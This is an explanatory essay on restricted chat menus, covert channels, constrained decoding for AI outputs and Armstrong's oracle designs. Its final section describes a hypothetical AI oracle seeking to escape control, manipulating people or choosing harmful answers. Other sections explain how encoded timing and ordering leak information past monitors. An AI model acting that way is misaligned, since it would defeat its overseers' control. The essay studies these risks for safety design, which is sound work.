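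In *Why Do Players Misuse Emotes in Hearthstone?*, Arjoranta and Siitonen studied how players turned the game's emotes into insults. They searched thread titles on the largest unofficial Hearthstone forum for terms such as "BM", short for bad manners, and analysed 76 threads from October 2013 to June 2015, about 332,000 words. Players said "Thanks" just after an opponent's mistake to mock them, and repeated "Greetings" while an opponent was thinking to mean "hurry up". "Well Played" could be a compliment at the end of a match and an insult just before the winning move. Some players chose a character whose "Thanks" already sounded sarcastic.

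These insults need no agreement in advance, because both players can see the state of the game and the timing makes the meaning clear. They therefore reach unwilling listeners, whom menu chat otherwise protects best. Menu chat still prevents much worse harms, since nobody can use "Well Played" to send a racial slur or ask for an address. But it cannot meet Disney's stricter standard. In SpeedChat, for example, a player could choose "Nice shot" after a miss.

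Players probably took offence at some messages that were not meant as insults. Forum users disagreed about almost everything, including whether it was ruder to concede a lost match or to play on. Some said they met bad manners in every game and others hardly ever, a difference Arjoranta and Siitonen attribute mostly to interpretation. With so little to go on, players read a lot into a single word and often misread it. A few thought the lack of typed chat encouraged rudeness because the victim could not answer back.

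Blizzard first tried removing phrases. During early testing it removed "Lucky", because "it was used for evil more than good". In April 2016 it replaced "Sorry" with "Wow". PC Gamer's *Hearthstone Classic doesn't feel right without the 'Sorry' emote* describes players sending "Sorry" repeatedly after a strong move, and two professionals sending it to each other in rapid succession in a 2015 tournament.

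The taunting continued with other words. When Arjoranta and Siitonen checked the forum in October 2016, some players were calling "Wow" the best emote for bad manners. A later post on Blizzard's own forum, *Sorry... Not sorry?*, argued that replacing "Sorry" had only changed which phrases people used as taunts. Sincere players lost their only good way to apologise for keeping an opponent waiting. Blizzard Entertainment apologised for bringing "Sorry" back for one day in its *4.1.26 Patch Notes* (2026), an April Fools' joke.

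Two other measures help the listener more. Hearthstone makes players wait between emotes, which prevents a barrage but not a single "Thanks" timed to insult. Roblox's limit of one preset message every 10 seconds should have the same effect. Hearthstone players can also "squelch" an opponent, which hides all of that opponent's emotes without notifying the opponent. This suits the problem well because the recipient decides what counts as an insult. However, players have to squelch again in every match, usually after the first insult, and many on the forum wanted a permanent setting.

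Hearthstone players who have been squelched can still irritate their opponents by deliberately running down the clock, or by playing every other card in their hand before the one that wins. Blizzard could hardly forbid players to take their turns slowly or badly. Arjoranta and Siitonen suggested designing the game so that fewer decks infuriate the people who face them, since players often felt that an opponent with an annoying deck deserved rudeness.

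Players of the car-football game Rocket League used friendly stock phrases as taunts. Rocket League's *We're Expanding Your Quick Chat Options* (2016) announced 27 more phrases that players had asked for, including "Nice one!". For the game's seventh birthday, its maker, Psyonix, asked seven well-known players for their favourite phrase (Rocket League, 2022). Two chose "Nice one!" and explained that it works as encouragement or as a taunt. A third chose "What a Save!", but "Only when used sarcastically of course." Psyonix published these answers on its own website, so the sarcasm can't have troubled it much. In PC Gamer's *Five annoying things that Rocket League players still do, years later*, the writer felt that players meant the phrases sarcastically about as often as sincerely, and found this "both awful and wonderful".

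### Talking somewhere else

A game's designers can control only what happens inside the game. The clearest case of players using another service to get around a chat menu is the Toontown codes they posted on message boards. The wiki that Techdirt quotes instead helped players learn shared meanings for menu phrases. Two strangers limited to SpeedChat would have struggled to agree that "Run!" meant R, but both could read about it on the wiki beforehand.

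In Hearthstone, a player can send their opponent a friend request after a match, and if the opponent accepts, the two can type to each other. Some losers used this to rant at the winner and then deleted the friendship before the winner could reply. Players have some protection because they can decline the request. But a request from someone who wants to insult them looks just like one from someone who enjoyed the match, and forum users had learned to be wary of both.

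Children who already know each other hardly need a workaround, because they can talk outside the game. Many of the children in Club Penguin knew each other from school, and members of the Whyville club shouted to one another across the classroom while they played. In *The Relationship between Online and Offline Play*, Marsh describes the boundary between online and offline play as increasingly blurred, with friendship and exclusion occurring in both. A menu can stop a bully from typing insults in the game, but not from insulting classmates in person.

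Restricted chat is therefore most effective against people who have no other way to reach a child. Even one short message can be useful to such a person if it tells the child where to continue the conversation. On the services children use now, no dictionary can prevent a move to another app once that invitation has got through, and the game's moderators can't see the conversation after it moves. Roblox's age groups are meant to stop the invitation from getting through.

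### Moderators and the missing numbers

Companies relied on people where restrictions failed. Whyville's chat filter stopped many bad words, and adult employees in red caps walked around looking for what it missed. Players had to pass a 20-question safety test before they could chat. They could silence another player, hide that player from their own view, or file a "911 report" to the staff.

In *Safeguarding Play in Virtual Worlds*, Kafai and Searle (2010) report that a stranger sexually propositioned one of the girls about six weeks into the after-school club. The stranger used ordinary words that the filter let through. The girl told the others and said she would report it. The club then hunted the stranger across several parts of Whyville, throwing pies at them and calling them names. The researchers were impressed that the children were not helpless, but thought the hunt came close to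 cyberbullying.

It was the only such incident Kafai and Searle saw among about 20 children in three months. Such incidents were not necessarily rare, since the children may have come across others at home or kept them to themselves. Kafai and Searle also had half a year of logs from 595 players, but they used these to reconstruct what happened, not to count evasions. They also searched Whyville's player-written newspaper for terms such as "911 report" and "harassment" and found 159 articles from 2000 to 2009, seven of which dealt with sexual harassment. An adult editor had chosen what to print, so these figures are a better guide to what the newspaper covered than to what happened in the game.

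A workaround that two players use by agreement can still upset a third person if they use it in a public room. One of the articles describes how its author went into a room to play tic-tac-toe and found two players acting out sex, leaving letters out of words to get them past the filter. She understood the messages as well as they did. One of the players left and the other swore at her, which the filter also missed.

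Players can also use safety tools against each other. In Collier's account, Club Penguin players reported others just to get them punished, which took one click and no explanation, and blocked players to make it obvious that they were not part of the group. A moderator at another site told Collier that about 90% of the abuse reports there were false alarms, made maliciously, by mistake or just to test the button. If that is typical, moderators spend most of their time on false alarms.

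Collier's list came from Sharon Duke Estroff, a parenting columnist who spent a couple of weeks in Club Penguin looking for problems on behalf of her eight-year-old son. Collier's 11-year-old son had played keenly for a few weeks and noticed only some cheating and occasional meanness. Calit2 (2010) reported on a longer study, in which a researcher named Black and several students spent at least eight hours a week for 20 weeks in Club Penguin and Webkinz. They studied how the sites help children develop literacy, learning and a sense of community, not how often children get around the chat restrictions.

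The companies were much better placed to find out. Every Toontown code and menu message went through Disney's server, so Disney could have counted how many codes players redeemed just after a long exchange of "OK" messages with someone they had met that day.

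## How much information can pass through a short menu?

Two players who share a code can send each other anything through a menu, as Toontown's players did when they used "Run!" for R. A shorter menu only slows them down, and the calculated delay is too small to make shortening the menu a strong safeguard.

### Counting the choices

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the mathematician Claude Shannon measured the information in a message by how many messages the sender could have chosen. He used the logarithm of that number so that the information in successive messages adds up. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A message chosen from a menu of N phrases therefore carries up to log₂ N bits. A series of k such messages can take Nᵏ forms and carries up to k log₂ N bits.

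Shannon left meaning out of the calculation. It makes no difference whether the phrases are about football or feelings, only how many there are.

Suppose a game lets each player send one phrase from a menu of 12 every 10 seconds, the limits that Roblox set for its developers. Each message carries up to 3.58 bits, so a player can send up to about 21.5 bits a minute. A ten-digit phone number is one of 10 billion possibilities, or 33.2 bits. Nine messages can distinguish only about 5 billion possibilities, so a player needs ten to send the number, and the tenth goes out a minute and a half after the first. Players can do this simply by assigning a different phrase to each digit.

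Suppose they want to pass on a six-character code made of letters and digits. There are 36⁶ such codes, about 2.2 billion, so each one takes 31.0 bits. The table shows the fewest messages that could carry the code and the time from the first message to the last.

| Phrases on the menu | Bits per message | Messages needed | Time with a 10-second pause | Time with a 20-second pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
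| 100 | 6.64 | 5 | 40 seconds | 1 min 20 s |
| 12 | 3.58 | 9 | 1 min 20 s | 2 min 40 s |
| 2 | 1 | 32 | 5 min 10 s | 10 min 20 s |

The players would need to convert the whole code into one large number and write it in base 12 to send it in nine messages from a menu of 12, and few children would do that. A simpler method is to use two phrases for each character, which requires 12 messages and a sheet of paper and takes half a minute longer.

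A menu's capacity falls only with the logarithm of its size. Cutting the menu from 100 phrases to 12 removes nearly nine-tenths of what honest players can say, but the code still requires less than twice as many messages. To halve the capacity of a 12-phrase menu, a designer would have to cut it to three or four phrases, whereas doubling the pause halves the capacity of any menu. A rate limit is therefore a much better way to slow down two players who are cooperating.

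Players can pass information even through a menu with one phrase. If they can send the phrase or stay silent in each 10-second slot, each slot carries one bit, and they can send the code in 32 slots.

### The hired program and the prisoners

Computer scientists had studied this problem since the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can forbid the program to write to the owner's files or send the owner messages. But the owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". For example, a bill that must be a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000 can carry about 10 bits.

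The program can also use covert channels, a term Lampson introduced in this paper. It can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and the owner's program can watch the machine speed up and slow down. Or, if a rule stops two programs from using a file at once, it can hold a file open to send a 1 and close it to send a 0. Lampson's version used one file for the bit and two more to show each side when the other was ready. Toontown's players said "Okay" after every character for the same reason.

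Lampson had a complete solution, at least in principle. The customer decides in advance everything that the program puts into these channels, including the amount of the bill. The operating system then makes the program comply, slowing it down if necessary, so the program has no choices left that it could use to signal. This would also work for chat, but someone other than the speaker would have to choose every phrase. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

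In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, described a case closer to menu chat. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages as long as he can read each one and finds it harmless. The problem grew out of work on nuclear test-ban treaties. Under such a treaty, a country hosting another's monitoring equipment would want to check that the equipment sent only the agreed data.

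*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the trick with a one-bit example. Each approved message has two encrypted forms, and both decode to the same text. The warden decodes the message and finds the text he expected. The other prisoner also works out which form was sent, and so learns one more bit. Simmons also showed that some digital signatures could hide a secret message as long as the open one.

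On a menu, "Thanks" and "Thank you" would work like the two encrypted forms. Having both gives players with a code an extra symbol without helping honest players. Designers can delete such duplicates with almost no loss, and a censor who can reword messages can do something similar. One twentieth-century censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" But merging "Reloading" with "Enemy nearby" would make the menu useless in a battle, and the differences that honest players need are enough for a code.

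### How slow is slow enough?

The US Defense Department tried to quantify acceptable leakage in its 1985 criteria for secure computer systems. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classed rates above 100 bits a second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. The department considered channels below 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings. It also said systems should be able to record the use of any channel faster than 1 bit every 10 seconds.

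The 12-phrase menu carries about 0.36 bits a second, which would have been acceptable under the guideline, although it is enough to deliver a phone number in 90 seconds. The guideline was written for computers full of classified files, where a spy might need to steal a great deal. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, published by the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) objected that the guideline's limits did not rest on any specific policy and that the right limit depends on the secret. He compared a collection of 10,000 satellite images with a 64-bit encryption key. A channel of 10,000 bits a second would take an hour to leak 18 of the images, less than 0.2% of the collection. At 0.1 bits a second, a hundred-thousandth of that speed, the key would leak in under 11 minutes. Because the key was valid for a login session of about eight hours,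 Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits a second.

Children nearly always want to exchange something short, such as a name, a phone number or an account on another app, which, like an encryption key, can pass through even a slow channel. For the 12-phrase menu to meet Gligor's stricter limit, each player would have to wait half an hour between messages.

Capacity is also a long-run average, so it can miss a short leak. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time, the second two units, the third four, and so on. Its capacity is zero because the average rate falls towards zero, yet it delivers four bits in 15 units. A game that doubled the pause after every message, starting at 10 seconds, would also have zero capacity, but two players could still pass on a phone number in 85 minutes. Moskowitz and Kang, who worked at the US Naval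 Research Laboratory, wanted designers to state not only the capacity but also how long a message they would tolerate leaking, how accurately and in what time.

Recording the messages is of limited help because, as Gligor noted, users can encrypt what they leak. Two players could do this by hand, replacing each phrase with one a secret number of places further down the menu. A moderator reading the log might well suspect a code from the strange series of football phrases, but could not tell whether it hid a phone number or a joke.

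For years, it was unclear whether anyone seriously exploited covert channels. A spy has to plant a program, find the secret and leak it slowly without setting off an alarm. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* reports that the security expert Bob Morris settled the question at a workshop with one word, "Yes". Menu chat is much easier to exploit because the people at both ends of the channel can agree to use it.

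### Noise, delay and fixed order

Noise reduces how much information a menu can carry. If a game randomly replaced one message in ten with a different phrase, the capacity of a 12-phrase menu would fall from 3.58 bits a message to 2.77. Players could overcome the errors by repeating themselves or using an error-correcting code. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets information through reliably however weak the signal, as long as there is one. The game would also change one in ten honest warnings of "Enemy nearby" into something else.

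Moskowitz and Kang analyzed a similar trade-off in a database where 15 users must all approve an update. One user can pass a secret bit to another by approving or vetoing an update. If each innocent user also vetoes 10% of updates at random, the capacity falls from 1 bit per update to about 0.15, by their formulas. But an honest user then needs nearly five attempts, on average, to get an update through. Noise can be less disruptive when it affects only timing. Gligor described "fuzzy time", which gives programs a slightly inaccurate clock and slowed one system by 5–6%.

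Adding delays slows a leak without garbling anything. Millen recalled a system with a setting that added a few milliseconds to every operation, and raising it far enough could make the leak as slow as desired. The delays also slow honest users. Gligor recommended putting some delays on error messages that honest users seldom trigger but that certain covert channels depend on.

Even with a minimum pause between messages, players can send extra information by choosing to wait longer. If both can measure the pauses to the nearest second, a 10-second wait and an 11-second wait can mean different things. Shannon's formula for symbols of unequal length then gives the 12-phrase menu a capacity of about 31.7 bits a minute, nearly 50% more than before. The game can remove most of this extra capacity by releasing messages only at fixed 10-second intervals. Sending nothing would still count as a thirteenth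 choice, so the capacity would be 22.2 bits a minute.

The same calculation applies to software that limits an AI to a fixed list of outputs. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives a limit of log₂(D + 1) bits per message when D values are allowed. The added 1 allows for one outcome that isn't on the list.

Rules about order reduce capacity by ruling out some sequences. Shannon calculated that a simple telegraph code, in which one space may not follow another, carries 0.539 bits per unit of time. Without that rule it would carry about 0.597, so the rule reduces capacity by about a tenth. Forbidding players to repeat their last phrase would reduce it by less, because they would still have 11 phrases to choose from.

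Fixing the order completely is far more effective. An AI agent that lists 12 meetings can put them in any of 479 million orders, so the order can carry 28.8 bits, almost enough for the whole six-character code. If other software sorts the list by date before anyone outside sees it, the order carries no information. The user loses very little, and the list may even be easier to read.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that gives agents only narrow, task-specific functions, combines several of these measures. The paper expects agents to leak information even so, through the timing of calls, the length of outputs, whether they make a call at all, and the choice between equally acceptable wordings. To limit these leaks, the system would release requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to standard sizes, require templates for sensitive work and impose rate limits. The paper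 does not claim that this would eliminate covert channels, but it expects the remaining leaks to be too slow to be of much practical use. The design is only conceptual, however, and even a slow leak could reveal a secret as short as Gligor's encryption key.

### What a listener without the code receives

A player who doesn't know the code still receives only sentences that the designers approved, so nobody can use the capacity of 21.5 bits a minute to insult that player.

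But the guarantee covers only the words, so players can still taunt opponents, for example by sending "Well Played" in Hearthstone just before making the winning move. The amount of information a menu can carry is a poor guide to this kind of harm, since one message is enough for an insult.

A shorter menu does help here, because the work of reviewing it is roughly proportional to its length. Someone has to consider how each phrase would sound in each situation. With 20 situations, a menu of 12 phrases has 240 combinations to review, and a menu of 100 has 2,000. The reviewer might decide that the game should offer "Nice shot" only after a shot that hits, which the software can check. A rule for "Well Played" is much harder to write, because the phrase is polite or rude depending on what the sender is about to do.

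A private code can also become common knowledge. The more Toontown players who read the wiki about spelling with menu phrases, the more who could understand a spelled-out insult, whether they wanted to or not. Designers can't rule this out when they approve the menu, because players may give the phrases new meanings years later. Designers would have to keep watching how players use them.

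## What is gained and lost when an AI may give only approved or fixed-format answers?

SpeedChat limited what children could tell each other, and designers can limit what an AI tells people in much the same way. They can write all its replies in advance, force its answers into a fixed format, or make it pick from a short list. The designers then know what an answer can look like, but the AI still chooses the answer and can choose badly.

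### Replies written by people

A scripted chatbot works like a flow chart. Writers prepare every message, and the user's reply determines which one comes next. The user either taps a button or types something that the software sorts into a preset category. A clinician can therefore read everything the chatbot could tell a patient before any patient uses it.

Woebot, a chatbot for anxiety and other problems, was a well-known example. AI Health Guide describes its conversations as scripted and multiple-choice. They drew on established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the company's product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough device" designation, which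 is meant to speed up review.

Woebot Health closed the app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025). She also thought that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it, according to STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025). If her explanation is right, we can infer little from the closure about whether scripts worked for patients, but it does suggest that approving every sentence in advance did not make regulatory approval cheap. The company had also begun to look beyond scripts. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, its staff (Campellone, Flom and colleagues) describe a randomised trial of a version that used generative AI, which composes new text.

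Scripted chatbots share two weaknesses with menu chat. They cannot respond usefully when a user raises something the writers did not foresee, and they can send an approved message at the wrong moment. For example, "Well done for sticking to your plan" is a kind message for someone who has been eating regular meals, but it is dangerous if the user's plan is to skip them.

Tessa, a chatbot about eating disorders, gave harmful advice once it was no longer limited to prewritten answers. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran it on software from a company called Cass. According to NPR (2023), the version that researchers tested could give only a limited number of prewritten responses, because the researchers thought AI was not ready for these patients. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa offline in May 2023,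 less than a week after announcing that it would replace its helpline's human staff. Tessa had recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA at first dismissed an advocate's complaint, then deleted its denial once there was evidence.

Reports of the cause conflicted. Wired's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) reported that Tessa was not built with generative AI, which was true of the version the researchers had tested. But Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the company had added a generative question-and-answer feature in a 2022 "systems upgrade", and that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

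Both could be right, since a contract can entitle a customer to upgrades without anyone explaining what a particular upgrade does. Neither disputed that Cass had changed the software, so patients were using a different system from the one the researchers had tested. The new feature is the most likely source of the advice, which Thompson said experts would never have put in the script. NEDA could have kept that advice from reaching patients with a final check that blocked any message not on the approved list, as long as Cass could not also change the check.

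Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end "open-ended" chat for under-18s. The announcement followed several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The phase-out began in the United States on November 24, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Teenagers could instead use Stories, which Roth (2025) compared to choose-your-own-adventure books in *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats*.

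Stories restricts teenagers more than it restricts the AI. A user who can only choose what happens next in a plot will find it hard to confide in a character or turn the conversation towards self-harm. But AI still writes the stories, and nobody appears to approve each sentence as Woebot's writers did.

There seems to be no public evidence of how the change has affected teenagers. They may have taken to Stories, moved to another chatbot or given a false age. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a fake age, though its undated page may predate later age checks. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists what under-18s can still do on the service, such as making videos and stories with the characters, but the list doesn't cover how many do so or whether they are safer.

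### How software enforces a format

Many AI systems write for other software, which needs answers in a fixed format. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software normally draws one at random according to these probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a step called masking before each draw. The software works out which tokens could still lead to text in the required format, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

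Suppose an insurer has a model read claims and fill in a field called "decision", which may hold only "approve", "refuse" or "escalate". Masking forces the model to start by writing the field's name and an opening quotation mark, because the format allows nothing else. The model has its first real choice at the next token. The table gives invented probabilities for a claim that the insurer should refuse.

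| Next token | What the model was about to write | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| den | "deny" | 40% | 0% |
| app | "applicant not eligible" or "approve" | 30% | 67% |
| ref | "refuse" | 10% | 22% |
| esc | "escalate" | 5% | 11% |
| All others | Various | 15% | 0% |

If the software draws "app", the mask then rules out "licant" and leaves only "rove", followed by a closing quotation mark. The model cannot answer "maybe" or write a paragraph apologizing, but it will probably approve a claim that it was about to reject. This is because the mask filters by spelling rather than meaning, so it removes "deny" even though the insurer would have accepted "refuse".

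The mask also checks only the next token. Suppose that, without the mask, "app" would have become "applicant not eligible" nine times out of ten. The complete answer "approve" then had a probability of 3%, compared with 10% for "refuse" and 5% for "escalate". If the software had chosen among the complete answers in proportion to these probabilities, it would have chosen "approve" 17% of the time. Masking one token at a time makes it choose "approve" 67% of the time, because it selects "app" without accounting for how unlikely "rove" was to follow.

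*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the same distortion with strings of five binary digits, where a string that starts with 0 may contain only 0s. Of the 17 permitted strings, 16 start with 1. A model that gives all five-digit binary strings equal probability should write 00000 one time in 17 under this rule, but with masking it does so half the time.

Designers can avoid much of this by naming the three options in the prompt, so that the model already favours them. Because the list is so short, the software can also calculate the probability of each complete answer and compare them directly. Designers can also check how much probability the permitted tokens had before masking, which was only 45% in the insurer's case. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls this share the "feasible mass" and shows that it governs how much the mask distorts the result. The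 insurer could send a claim to a person whenever the share is low.

Checking the whole vocabulary against the required format before every token would be slow. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, sped this up by converting the format into a finite-state machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. They listed in advance which tokens fit each stage, so the software can look up the permitted tokens instead of testing all of them. In one example, the model must write a decimal number using a vocabulary of "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". The software rules out "A" at the start. If the model writes ".2", the software also rules out "." and ".2", because a number cannot have two decimal points, and only "42" and "1" remain.

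Willard and Louf also asked GPT-2, a small early model, when the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without restrictions, it answered that he was born around 1895, near Paris. When they forced it to answer with a year beginning with 19, it wrote 1952. Chomsky was born in 1928, so both answers are wrong, but the second is in the right format and a database would accept it.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a model trained to follow complicated formats matched the required format 93% of the time, and that adding masking (constrained decoding) raised this to 100%. OpenAI warned that the contents could still be wrong, and that the format could fail if the model refused an unsafe request or ran out of space partway through. OpenAI's guide for newer models gives the same two exceptions, so a program that reads the insurer's "decision" field must be able to handle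 a missing decision.

Constraining a model's output to a fixed format can fail when the format is very large. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested how well the constrained modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic extract information from documents. Each provider supports only some kinds of format, and none of the output was valid for company filings with 369 fields.

Such a failure is easy to notice, but a mistake in a valid format is more dangerous because the next program accepts it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies such mistakes as the main worry with small models, which may use much of their limited ability to get the format right, leaving too little for the answer.

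### Does a fixed format make models less accurate?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found large losses from fixed formats on reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered in ordinary text. It solved 75% when the prompt asked for JSON, a common format made of labelled fields, and 49% when the prompt also specified which fields to use. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, scored about 89% in all three cases.

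The order of the fields explained one of the worst results. In a task that asked for the last letter of each of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON responses always put the answer before the reasoning, so the model gave its answer without first working through the problem.

Restrictions could also help. In JSON mode, Gemini did much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, perhaps because the format kept it to the available options. The insurer's decision partly resembles both kinds of task, because it has few permitted answers but the model may have to reason to find the right one.

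In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected on behalf of .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for free and restricted answers. One of the JSON prompts included the instruction to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or describing any tool. Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which scored slightly higher on all three when its answers were restricted. On the last-letter task, it scored 77% with masking and 73% without, using the same prompt. That is a difference of about six answers out of 150, which is too small to establish a gain, and the company has an interest in finding one. But Kurt's objection to the prompts is sound, and his results make it unlikely that masking caused the large losses on these tasks.

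*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it by masking. In six open models, asking reduced accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Masking raised the share of answers in a valid format from 56% to 92%, but reduced accuracy by a further 1.6 points on average.

Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked to answer in a particular format. But when OpenAI's software forced one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, to answer mathematics problems in XML, another format with labelled parts, its accuracy fell from 89% to about 30%. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". It had no such trouble with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it mainly on that format.

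Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking cannot make the right answer less likely under certain conditions. The prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the mask must permit the right answer. Let P be the probability of the right answer without masking, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to that answer. Masking changes the probability of the right answer to:

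P ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)

No Z can be more than 1, so the result is at least P. In the insurer's case, masking raises the probability of "refuse" from 10% to 22% (10% divided by 0.45).

But masking also raises "approve" from 3% to 67%. In the proof, "deny" counts as a wrong answer because it does not fit the format, although a person reading it would have made the right decision. If a malformed answer only causes a delay and a wrong approval costs money, the insurer could be worse off with masking even though measured accuracy improves.

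In tests on eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or beat free output when the prompt and format were the same. The gains reached 17.4% when the mask contained extra information about the answer, such as how many letters it had.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had found. Asking three models for JSON had little effect, and even helped two of them, while enforcing the format lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. This need not contradict the proof, which assumes that the reasoning stays the same, because a mask that covers the whole reply can also change how the model reasons. The effect varies so much between models that developers have to test the one they plan to use.

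Letting the model reason before it has to fit the format recovers most of the lost accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the model first answered freely and then rewrote its answer in the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, a model with a billion parameters gave correct answers in the right format to 15% of school mathematics problems, and to 39% when it wrote a free-form draft first.

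The second step roughly doubles the amount of text the model has to produce. The draft can also contain anything, so developers who want a fixed format for safety have to keep the draft away from users and other programs.

### Oracles that choose from a list

The insurer worries about a model that makes mistakes, whereas *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers a powerful AI that wants to escape its owners' control. The paper calls this AI an oracle because it can affect the world only by answering questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) had already warned that people could fall for an oracle's tricks or come to depend on it.

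Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a worst case in which the oracle could be arbitrarily intelligent, it would get its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one answer would persuade people to release it. An oracle that could write anything would find that answer and give it. They did not know whether such an AI would ever exist, but reasoned that a design that was safe in this case should also be safe with a weaker AI.

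A "low-bandwidth oracle" has to choose from a list of answers that people believe are safe. If the answer that would lead to its release is not on the list, the oracle cannot give it, however intelligent it is. At the extreme, it can answer only yes or no. Designers who wanted longer answers could estimate the length of the shortest message that could manipulate someone, and allow only answers shorter than that.

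A list of approved answers also stops the oracle from choosing its own wording. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle rewarded for being right may word a prediction so that people make it come true.

A short answer can still be useful. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle is given a list of companies and picks the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If its choice ranks r out of n, the reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. For questions harder to score, such as which research project to fund, they suggested funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random. The oracle's reward would depend on how much better people thought its project had done than the random one.

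The design requires an oracle that maximizes only the reward for its current answer. An oracle that also maximized later rewards could give a series of individually harmless answers that became dangerous together, much as the words for a giraffe and a bunny did in KA-Worlds. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers when people trust only messages of up to 5 bits. People could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each oracle would choose from 32 safe messages, but nobody would have checked the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise checking and rewarding each oracle's answer before asking the next.

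Another difficulty is that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiments, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the company would have made 6 without a prediction, predicting 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, while predicting 10.5 leads to a profit of exactly 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore choose 10.5 if that figure was on its list, and would in effect be setting the company's profit.

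Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "counterfactual oracle", avoids this. Software occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and the oracle is rewarded for accuracy only then. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer, so it would predict 6. The prediction may be less useful to people who do read it, because it describes what would have happened if nobody had.

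The restrictions also rule out most ordinary conversation. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong acknowledged that users of either design could not ask whatever they liked or have long discussions to clarify what they meant.

The most serious objection to the list is that a single well-chosen answer can do harm. In one of the post's examples, the oracle chooses which of a million AI safety projects to fund. Its answer carries about 20 bits, too few for it to argue with anyone but enough for it to pick the most damaging project. One commenter imagined a hostile AI about to emerge and an oracle with an option on its list that would stop it. The oracle would recommend a different option if the hostile AI, once in power, would give it the maximum reward.

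People usually ask for advice because they don't know what each option will lead to, so it doesn't help them much to reply, as Armstrong and O'Rourke could, that a list with a harmful option on it was never safe. To be sure that a list is safe, they would have to be willing to follow any answer on it, even one chosen by an enemy. A hospital could do this if it only wanted to know which of ten treatments works best and all ten had passed safety trials, but nobody could do it with a million untested projects, where good advice would be worth much more.

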